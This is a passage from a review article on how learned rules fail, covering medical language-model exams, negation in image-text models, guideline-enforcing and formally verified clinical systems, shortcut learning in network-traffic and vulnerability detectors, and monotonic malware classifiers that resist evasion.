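| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% |

Bedi and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign of pattern matching, arguing that a model that truly reasoned would do equally well on both versions. But the altered questions are logically harder. A model can answer an ordinary question by finding the right option more plausible than the others, but to choose "None of the other answers" it has to reject every other option. If it rejects each of three wrong options with probability 0.9, independently, it will reject all three only 73% of the time. Even a model that reasons fairly well would therefore lose some accuracy. The results do show that a model with a high exam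 score may still fail to notice when no option fits. The two models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least accuracy.

Newer models do better. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) ran a similar test with 100 MedQA questions. One version replaced the right option with a statement that none of the others was correct. Another removed the description of the patient and added the option "There is not enough information to answer this question".

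| Model | Wrong on original questions | Wrong after right option removed | Wrong after patient description removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 18% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 12% | 17% |
| Grok 4.3 | 4% | 11% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4% | 6% | 15% |

In the 2025 study, error rates on altered questions ranged from 16% to 57%. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain because Afrasyab's prompt told the models that one option might say the answer was missing. On a second set of exam questions, the same four models chose a wrong option 25% to 41% of the time when the right one was removed.

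On that second set, the models also gave a medical answer to 86–92% of questions after Afrasyab removed the patient description. He attributes this to the test, where answering was often not a mistake because many questions were short enough to answer from what remained.

*CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on difficult real cases from the medical journal JAMA, each with three wrong answers and one option to decline, and varied the wording of that option. GPT-5.2 declined about half the time when the option read "None of the Above", 25% of the time when it read "I don't know", and 20% when it read "I need assistance". A model that reliably rejected wrong answers would have declined every time, whatever the wording. However, the three phrases are not fully equivalent, because a model that has confidently diagnosed a disease missing from the list can truthfully say "None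 of the Above" but not "I don't know".

Guo and colleagues also found that as models in the Gemma and Llama families grew larger, they improved more at picking the right answer than at declining to answer when no right answer was offered, so the gap between the two abilities widened.

Patients usually describe their problems in their own words, without a list of options. To imitate this, Afrasyab took 50 medical conversations and deleted the second half of the user's last message. A good reply would ask for the missing information or acknowledge the uncertainty. According to AI judges from other companies, the models instead answered confidently in between 8% (Claude Opus 4.8) and 33% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) of cases.

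These rates may be too low, because the AI judges were lenient. They accepted 66% to 84% of a sample of 50 replies, while two independent clinicians accepted 52% and 70%. But the deletions were crude. Afrasyab judged that 14 of the 33 shortened conversations behind that sample could still be answered, so a confident reply to one of those was not necessarily unsafe.

### "No pneumonia is seen"

Radiology reports often state what an image does not show, so a model that matches reports with images has to handle "no" correctly. Many such models turn the image and each candidate description into vectors, then choose the description whose vector is closest to the image's. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) found in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* that these models give "a dog" and "no dog" nearly the same vector.

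On one set of ordinary photographs, the model CLIP picked the correct description from four options 82% of the time when that description named something present, but only 3% of the time when it named something absent. Guessing would have scored 25%. A score so far below chance suggests a consistent shortcut, in which CLIP matches the things named in a description to those in the picture and ignores "not". For a photograph of a dog, it would rate "This image does not include a dog" higher than "This image does not include a cat".

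Alhamoud and colleagues tested two medical models on chest X-rays. In the control task, the models chose between "This image shows Lung Opacity" and "This image shows Atelectasis" (collapsed lung tissue). In the negation task, they chose between "This image shows Lung Opacity" and "This image does not show Lung Opacity". Performance on the negation task was 15.8% lower for BioMedCLIP and 33.2% lower for CONCH. Negation may not explain the whole difference, because distinguishing two conditions is a different visual task from detecting one.

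*NAST* (2026) reports a more closely matched comparison. Two sets of options for the same X-ray differed only in one phrase, either "No pneumonia is seen" or "Aerated alveoli are seen", meaning that the lung's air sacs contain air. Medical models consistently did better with the affirmative phrase. The phrases are not perfect equivalents, because pneumonia can affect one part of a lung and leave air in the rest. The researchers also trained a model to handle negation, and it became better at telling affirmative from negated statements without losing its general ability to match images with text.

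If two descriptions have the same vector, both get the same score when compared with the image, however clear the X-ray is. This failure differs from the one in language models, which represent "not" internally even when they answer wrongly.

### High scores and rare cases

Current models do well on tests of medical knowledge. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* (2026), four models released in 2025 scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from the Japanese national medical examination. Scores have also risen quickly. In *Performance of Reasoning and Comparator Large Language Models on Nephrology Multiple-choice Questions* (2026), GPT-5 answered 87.6% of 209 questions about kidney disease correctly, compared with 69.9% for the older GPT-4o.

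Clinical practice differs from exams, however. Models do well on specialist exam questions but less well at complex medical reasoning, according to Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026) in *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. A systematic review, *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (2026), concludes that the evidence does not yet support using language models where the stakes are high. Its literature search dates from January 2025, so it provides little evidence about the latest models. More realistic studies are under way. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* (2026) mentions randomised studies of how well doctors perform patient-care tasks, and studies of doctors and AI making diagnoses together.

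A randomised trial could catch a fault like the asthma rule. If a model decided which patients to admit, the asthma patients it sent home would do worse than those who received usual care. Old records cannot show this because they contain only the results of usual care.

Trials are much less informative about rules for rare cases. Suppose a safety rule applies to one patient in 500. A trial with 1,000 patients would include about two such cases, and a system that got both wrong could still be right about 99.8% of patients. To be 95% confident that a system breaks the rule in fewer than 1% of the relevant cases, researchers would need to see about 300 of them with no failures, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. That would take a trial with about 150,000 patients. When experts already know the rule, it is easier to write it down and enforce it.

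### EndoGov

EndoGov, the system that Dai and colleagues built for endometrial cancer, enforces guideline rules that override other findings. Under European guidelines, for example, a certain mutation in the gene POLE puts a patient in the low-risk group, however aggressive the tumour looks under a microscope. Only 48 of the 541 patients in the main dataset had this mutation, so a network could ignore it and still be accurate on average. Dai and colleagues report that three of their comparison networks broke the overriding rules in between 6.4% and 7.8% of the cases where such a rule applied.

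EndoGov separates finding the facts from applying the rules. Its first stage extracts the tumour's appearance, molecular type and stage from images, laboratory data and patient records, partly with neural networks. An ordinary program then checks these facts against 12 rules written from the guidelines and applies the matching rule with the highest priority. These are some of the rules:

| Priority | Condition | Risk group |
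|---|---|---|
| 1 | POLE mutation | Low |
| 2 | Abnormal p53 (a tumour-suppressing protein) | High |
| 2, as an exception to the rule above | Abnormal p53 AND stage IA AND no growth into the muscle of the womb | High-intermediate |
| 4 | Stage III or later | High |

The overriding rules settled 279 of the 541 cases. For the others, EndoGov followed the guidelines' general risk table and consulted a language model, GPT-4o, when the result was uncertain. EndoGov was correct for 94.3% of patients, compared with 90.4% for the best network.

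The answer is guaranteed to comply with the overriding rules, whichever language model is attached, if the first stage supplies the right facts and the program contains the right rules. Both conditions sometimes failed. In an audit of 212 patients with a POLE mutation or abnormal p53, the first stage missed the decisive fact in 11. Six of these patients ended up in the right group anyway, and five (2.4% of the 212) did not.

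The program itself also made mistakes. It wrongly applied the exception for abnormal p53 to two patients. This happened with every language model tested, because that step doesn't use one. A mistake in a written rule is at least easy to locate and correct. Dai and colleagues report a violation rate of 0.0% for cases in which the first stage had found the decisive fact, but that figure comes from the audit, which left out 12 borderline cases, including these two.

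On the 95 patients from the second collection, EndoGov was right 84.2% of the time, far more often than the networks. But it placed 14 of the 27 high-risk patients in a lower-risk group, and these made up all but one of its 15 errors. In all 15, the first stage had misidentified the patient's molecular type. The program did not break its rule about p53 in these cases, because it never received the fact that would have triggered the rule. The correct answers for this test came from the same guidelines as the rules, so the test could not show whether the guidelines put patients in the right groups.

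GPT-4o on its own broke the overriding rules in 17.3% of the cases where they applied. A version of the system that kept the written rules but used logistic regression instead of a language model never broke them, and it was correct for 88.4% of patients. The program therefore guarantees compliance, and the language model mainly improves accuracy where no overriding rule applies.

### Vancomycert

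The antibiotic vancomycin treats severe infections, but too much in the blood can damage the kidneys and too little may leave the infection untreated. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to choose a dose every 12 hours from the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. They proved that, in a simple model of the body, the network's doses never raise the drug concentration above a set limit, however long the treatment lasts.

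In that model, a single dose D produces this concentration after t hours:

C(D, t) = D·kₐ / (V·(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑ·t) − e^(−kₐ·t)),

where kₐ is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug, kₑ is the rate at which it eliminates it, and V is the volume through which the drug spreads. If kₐ is 0.2 per hour and kₑ is 0.1 per hour, for example, the concentration peaks after about seven hours at D/(2V). With a volume of 50 litres, each 100 mg then adds at most 1 mg per litre. If the limit is 20 mg per litre and the patient's blood already contains 12, any dose up to 800 mg is safe.

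The network must ensure that the current concentration plus the highest rise that the new dose can cause does not exceed the limit. If this condition holds, the patient stays within the limit until the next dose. If the time between doses is at least as long as a dose takes to peak, all earlier doses will have peaked by the time the next one is given, and what remains of them can only fall. The same argument therefore applies to every later dose.

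Marabou, the program that Prophecy uses to search for counterexamples, checks that the network meets this condition. The check covers every combination of inputs for patients aged 18 to 89 who weigh 50 to 100 kg, within set ranges for the other three measurements. Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, verifies the argument that extends the result to any number of doses. Rocq doesn't check Marabou's result, so an error in Marabou could invalidate the proof.

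The guarantee also depends on how well the equations describe the patient. They treat the body as a single container and assume that the patient takes the drug by mouth, whereas doctors usually give vancomycin for severe infections through a vein. The values used for each patient must also be right. If the volume in the example were really 25 litres, the "safe" dose of 800 mg would add up to 16 mg per litre and raise the concentration to as much as 28. The theorem's total counts only the drug from the system's own doses. It leaves out any drug already in the blood at the start, which affects only the choice of the first dose, although the same argument could be extended to include it.

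If the equations and values are right, a hospital could get the same protection without verifying the network. An ordinary program could calculate the largest safe dose and reduce any higher dose to that amount, much like the external checks that Kong and colleagues recommend. A verified network has the advantage that its doses never need correcting.

Neither approach ensures that the patient receives enough vancomycin. A network that always prescribed a tiny dose would pass the proof and leave the infection untreated. Sirman and colleagues trained their network on simulated patients to demonstrate the method, and did not evaluate how well the network treats infections.

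## Learned rules in security

In security, attackers look for inputs on which a learned rule fails, whereas in medicine the rule fails when patients happen to differ from those in the training data. Attackers can also reuse any such inputs they find. A filter that catches 99% of malicious files in a test may catch none if an attacker finds a way to make every file resemble the 1% it missed. Average accuracy on past attacks is therefore a poor guide to how a detector will perform once attackers adapt to it.

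More than twenty years ago, Lowd and Meek showed that adding a few words typical of legitimate email could get spam past a filter (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, *More Is Never Less*, 2026). In a later experiment, adding harmless content to malicious PDFs lowered a detector's threat scores from nearly 100% to a median of about 33%, because the added material outweighed the malicious part, which was still there.

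Attackers can also change programs more freely than pictures. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) points out that an altered picture must still look right to a person, so researchers usually assume small changes. An altered program only has to keep working, so an attacker can change much more of it. Proofs that cover only small changes, like those for image classifiers, therefore offer little protection against altered malware.

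### Shortcuts in network traffic

In *AI/ML for Network Security*, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) examined seven published systems, nearly all designed to classify network traffic. Their tool, Trustee, trains a decision tree to imitate a system's answers, as TREPAN does. It can then cut the tree down to its most-used branches so an expert can judge whether they make sense.

One of the systems was a neural network that identifies traffic sent through a VPN, an encrypted connection that hides what it carries. The network reads 784 bytes from each session, and its designers had reported precision and recall of at least 99.9%. Trustee's tree matched the network's answers on every test case using only three checks, each on a single byte.

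None of those bytes revealed whether the traffic came from a VPN. The tree's main rule, "if byte 49 is at most 17, the traffic is VPN", detected how someone had recorded the traffic. Every recording of ordinary traffic in the dataset included an Ethernet header, a label added by network hardware, but about 90% of the VPN recordings did not, so the bytes that followed were in different positions. In most VPN samples, byte 49 was a code for the protocol, either 6 or 17. In the other samples, it was part of a hardware address and usually a larger number.

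Jacobs and colleagues then changed the three bytes in the VPN samples to resemble those in ordinary traffic. According to the tree, the network should now have misclassified all of these samples, but its scores did not change. The scores fell only when the researchers altered longer stretches of bytes.

| Bytes altered | Average precision | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.959 | 0.956 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.959 | 0.956 |
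| 32 to 63 | 0.889 | 0.861 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.831 | 0.757 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.753 | 0.555 |

The tree matched the network's output on every test case, but it missed other shortcuts that the network could use in place of the ones the tree found. The last result probably means that the altered bytes misled the network into putting nearly all the samples in one class. Jacobs and colleagues compare this result to flipping a coin, but a coin would give a precision of about 0.5.

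Two other cases show how such shortcuts fail on new data. A random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote, not a neural network) had perfect scores on Heartbleed, an attack on a flaw in encryption software. The test data contained as few as three examples, and the connections in the recorded attacks had stayed open unusually long. Jacobs and colleagues generated 1,000 new examples with shorter connections, and the classifier recognised none of them. Another system had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.999 on a public collection of attacks, but it recognised none of 1,344 attempts to overload a server in traffic from a university campus.

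Jacobs and colleagues stress that their cases are not representative, because they could examine only systems whose code and data were public. Their method also depends on an expert noticing that a rule makes no sense, so a tree without suspicious branches does not show that a system is sound.

### Rewriting code without changing what it does

Researchers have since found similar weaknesses in models that search source code for security flaws. In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme (2023) tested six language models trained to decide whether a function (a named section of a program) contains a flaw. They rewrote the functions in 11 ways without changing what the code did, such as by renaming variables or adding statements that never run.

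The models scored lower when Risse and Böhme tested them on rewritten code. Training the models on the same kind of rewriting recovered about two-thirds of the loss, but training them on a different kind left their scores lower than they were without the extra training. The models had learned to ignore particular changes without learning what makes code unsafe.

Risse and Böhme also collected about 13,100 flawed functions together with their repaired versions. Models trained on the usual data could not tell the two apart, and on average did worse than guessing.

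Some detectors are much less sensitive to rewriting. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) reports that four kinds of rewriting lowered the performance of one model, UniXcoder, by only 0.1% on average. But low sensitivity doesn't show that a detector is reliable, since rewriting would also have no effect on one that labelled every function safe. Hand-written rules can also depend on how a programmer expresses a computation. *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert* (2026) uses a language model to search for natural rewrites that keep a flaw but hide it from CodeQL, an analyser based on such rules.

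### Benchmarks without the necessary context

A more basic criticism is that these detectors often can't see enough code to answer the question they are given. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, surveyed 81 papers and found that in 88% of them the task was to decide whether a single function, seen on its own, contained a flaw. For example, a function that divides by a number from another part of the program will crash if that number is zero, but the detector doesn't see the code that determines whether it can be zero.

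Two researchers examined 300 functions that three popular datasets labelled as vulnerable. They confirmed a flaw in only 151, and could not have identified any of those flaws from the function alone. For 82 of 90 functions labelled as safe, they were able to describe surrounding code that would make the function vulnerable.

To find out how detectors could still score well, Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word counts, without word order. The last column below gives the approximate F1 of a detector that calls every function vulnerable, calculated from the share of vulnerable functions in each dataset.

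| Dataset | Best published detector | Word counts only | Always "vulnerable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 96% | 86% | 9% |
| Devign | 68% | 62% | 65% |
| DiverseVul | 48% | 11% | 10% |

The BigVul result is strong evidence that a detector can score well on that dataset without understanding the code. On Devign, the best detector's F1 is only slightly higher than that of a constant answer, so the measure is not very informative. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) makes this criticism more generally. On DiverseVul, word counts hardly helped, so the best detector must have used something else. Risse and colleagues acknowledge that they did not prove published detectors rely on word counts.

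### Findings that a test can confirm

Despite these failures, AI models found serious flaws in real software in 2026. On October 21, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, released fixes for two critical flaws found with AI (Constantin, *PHP2Shell*, 2026). Both were rated 9.2 out of 10 for severity and could let attackers run their own code on a server without logging in (Alspach, *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*, 2026). OpenAI said that the firm Calif had used OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to identify one of them (EconoTimes, *AI-Assisted Research Identified One of Two Critical PHP Flaws*, 2026). Security companies saw attempts to exploit the flaws even before the fixes came out (Arghire, *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, 2026).

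GPT-5.6 Sol is still sensitive to how programmers arrange their code. Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, tested seven models as agents that could explore a whole codebase. To succeed, an agent had to produce an input that crashed the flawed version of a program but not the repaired one. The researchers then rewrote the programs in ways common in software development, such as moving repeated code into a shared function, and used tests to check that the behaviour and the flaw remained.

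When Zhu and colleagues rewrote the code, the average success rate fell from 32.8% to 19.1% across all the agents, and from 63.3% to 36.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol which kind of rewriting they had used raised its success rate by only 3.5 percentage points. The drop may be exaggerated, because the researchers chose tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved in their original form, and it may have solved some of them because the original arrangement of the code happened to suit the model.

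An inconsistent model can still be useful for finding flaws because its reports can be tested. In 80% of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures, it submitted an input that triggered nothing, and running the program with that input exposed the mistake. Suppose a model finds a certain flaw in one run out of five and makes a false report in the other four. If the runs are independent, ten runs have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of finding the flaw at least once, and testing removes the false reports. Real runs are not fully independent, however. When Zhu and colleagues repeated tasks up to nine times, the gap between original and rewritten code hardly changed.

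*Beyond True or False* (2026) warns against trusting the reasoning in vulnerability reports written by language models. A successful test confirms that the reported flaw exists, but not that the model's explanation of it is correct.

No comparable test exists for a verdict of "safe". As Risse and colleagues note, an input that triggers a flaw proves that the flaw is present, but in practice nobody can be certain that there are none. If a detector examines 10,000 functions, of which 50 are vulnerable, and misses ten, those ten are among the thousands it called safe. An attacker may need only one. Running the detector again may not help, since it can make the same mistake every time.

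The same difference can favour attackers when a classifier screens files for malware. An attacker who can submit files to the classifier finds out at once whether an altered file gets through, while the defender may never learn that it did. Proving that the classifier follows a rule would remove the need to test every possible alteration, but this is hard to do for a trained network, so some designers build the rule in.

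### Detectors that ignore harmless additions

In a *monotonic* classifier, adding a feature can never lower the threat score. Suppose a program's suspicious features contribute 5 points and the classifier flags any program that scores above 2. If each harmless feature subtracts 1 point, an attacker can avoid detection by adding three of them. If the classifier is monotonic, the score stays at 5 or higher whatever the attacker adds. Microsoft explains that attackers have to remove malicious features to evade such a classifier.

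A monotonic classifier can combine features with AND and OR but not with NOT. It cannot represent the hospital rule "fever AND stiff neck AND NOT recent vaccination", or treat a program as less suspicious because a known company has signed it. This is why monotonic classifiers tend to be less accurate. Their monotonicity holds for every possible set of features because the design imposes it, so it is not an emergent rule.

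*Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) proposed this defence and tested it on more than a million programs. The classifier detected 62% of malware while raising false alarms for 1% of harmless programs. The detection rate was about 13% lower than that of an ordinary classifier.

The guarantee also depends on the features. Gimenez and colleagues proved that a monotonic classifier resists a given set of changes if those changes can never reduce any feature. The number of sections in a program meets this condition when attackers can only add sections, but the proportion of a certain character in its text does not, because adding other characters lowers it. They compared 40 features chosen to meet this condition with EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features that includes proportions. They ran eight automated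 attacks on 200 malware samples that each classifier had detected.

| Network | Features | AUC | Malware still detected after all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40 chosen | 89.9% | 100% |
| Monotonic | 40 chosen | 69.0% | 100% |
| Ordinary | EMBER | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotonic | EMBER | 87.4% | 71.5% |

With EMBER, the monotonic network was less accurate and easier to evade. Both networks withstood every attack tried with the chosen features, but the monotonic one had a much lower AUC. The monotonic network's advantage is its guarantee, which also covers untried attacks as long as they only increase the features.

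Gimenez and colleagues also proved a converse, that every robust detector is monotonic for a suitable choice of program features. This result is of limited help because the detector's own score can serve as the feature.

Herzog and colleagues measured the drawbacks of monotonicity on Android apps. They trained malware detectors on apps from 2021, updated them every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. The strongest attack could add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps to each malicious one. "Evaded" below means the share of detected malware that this attack disguised.

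| Design | Ordinary: F1 | Ordinary: evaded | Monotonic: F1 | Monotonic: evaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 30.5% | 100% | 23.6% | 0% |
| Decision trees | 38.1% | 100% | 23.9% | 0% |
| Neural network | 37.5% | 100% | 13.1% | 0% |
| MalSets | 48.1% | 96.5% | 38.4% | 0% |

About 9.5% of the apps in the test period were malicious, so flagging every app would give an F1 of about 17%. The monotonic version of the ordinary neural network scored lower. Like the proof that a network never prescribes too much vancomycin, the monotonicity guarantee does not make the system useful, since a detector that flagged every app would also satisfy it. Applying the restriction only to the network's last layer lowered F1 to 17.5%, and the strongest attack still succeeded every time.

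MalSets, designed by Herzog and colleagues, loses less accuracy because it restricts only the final step. A small network turns each feature of an app into a list of numbers, and MalSets keeps the largest number in each position. If two features give (3, 0) and (0, 2), the result is (3, 2), and adding a harmless feature with (1, 1) changes nothing. The final layer takes a weighted sum of these numbers, using weights that cannot be negative. The small network can be as complicated as necessary, because added features do not affect its output for existing ones.

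MalSets also reads every feature, whereas the other detectors use a fixed list of 10,000. A monotonic detector that flags a malicious app must also flag any harmless app that has all the same features and more. Herzog and colleagues found such a harmless app for 32% of malware when the detector used the fixed list, but for only 3% when it could use every feature.

Designers can impose other rules in a similar way. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) describes classifiers that are trained to satisfy stated properties and then verified to do so for all inputs. One property lets an account's threat score fall only as its number of followers rises, so an attacker has to pay for followers to lower the score. Another prevents an attacker from reversing a high-confidence "malicious" verdict by changing only one feature that is cheap to alter.

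Each of these guarantees covers only the changes its designers considered. A monotonic malware detector does not stop attackers from removing or disguising malicious features, or from corrupting its training data. It also cannot help with malware it failed to detect in the first place.
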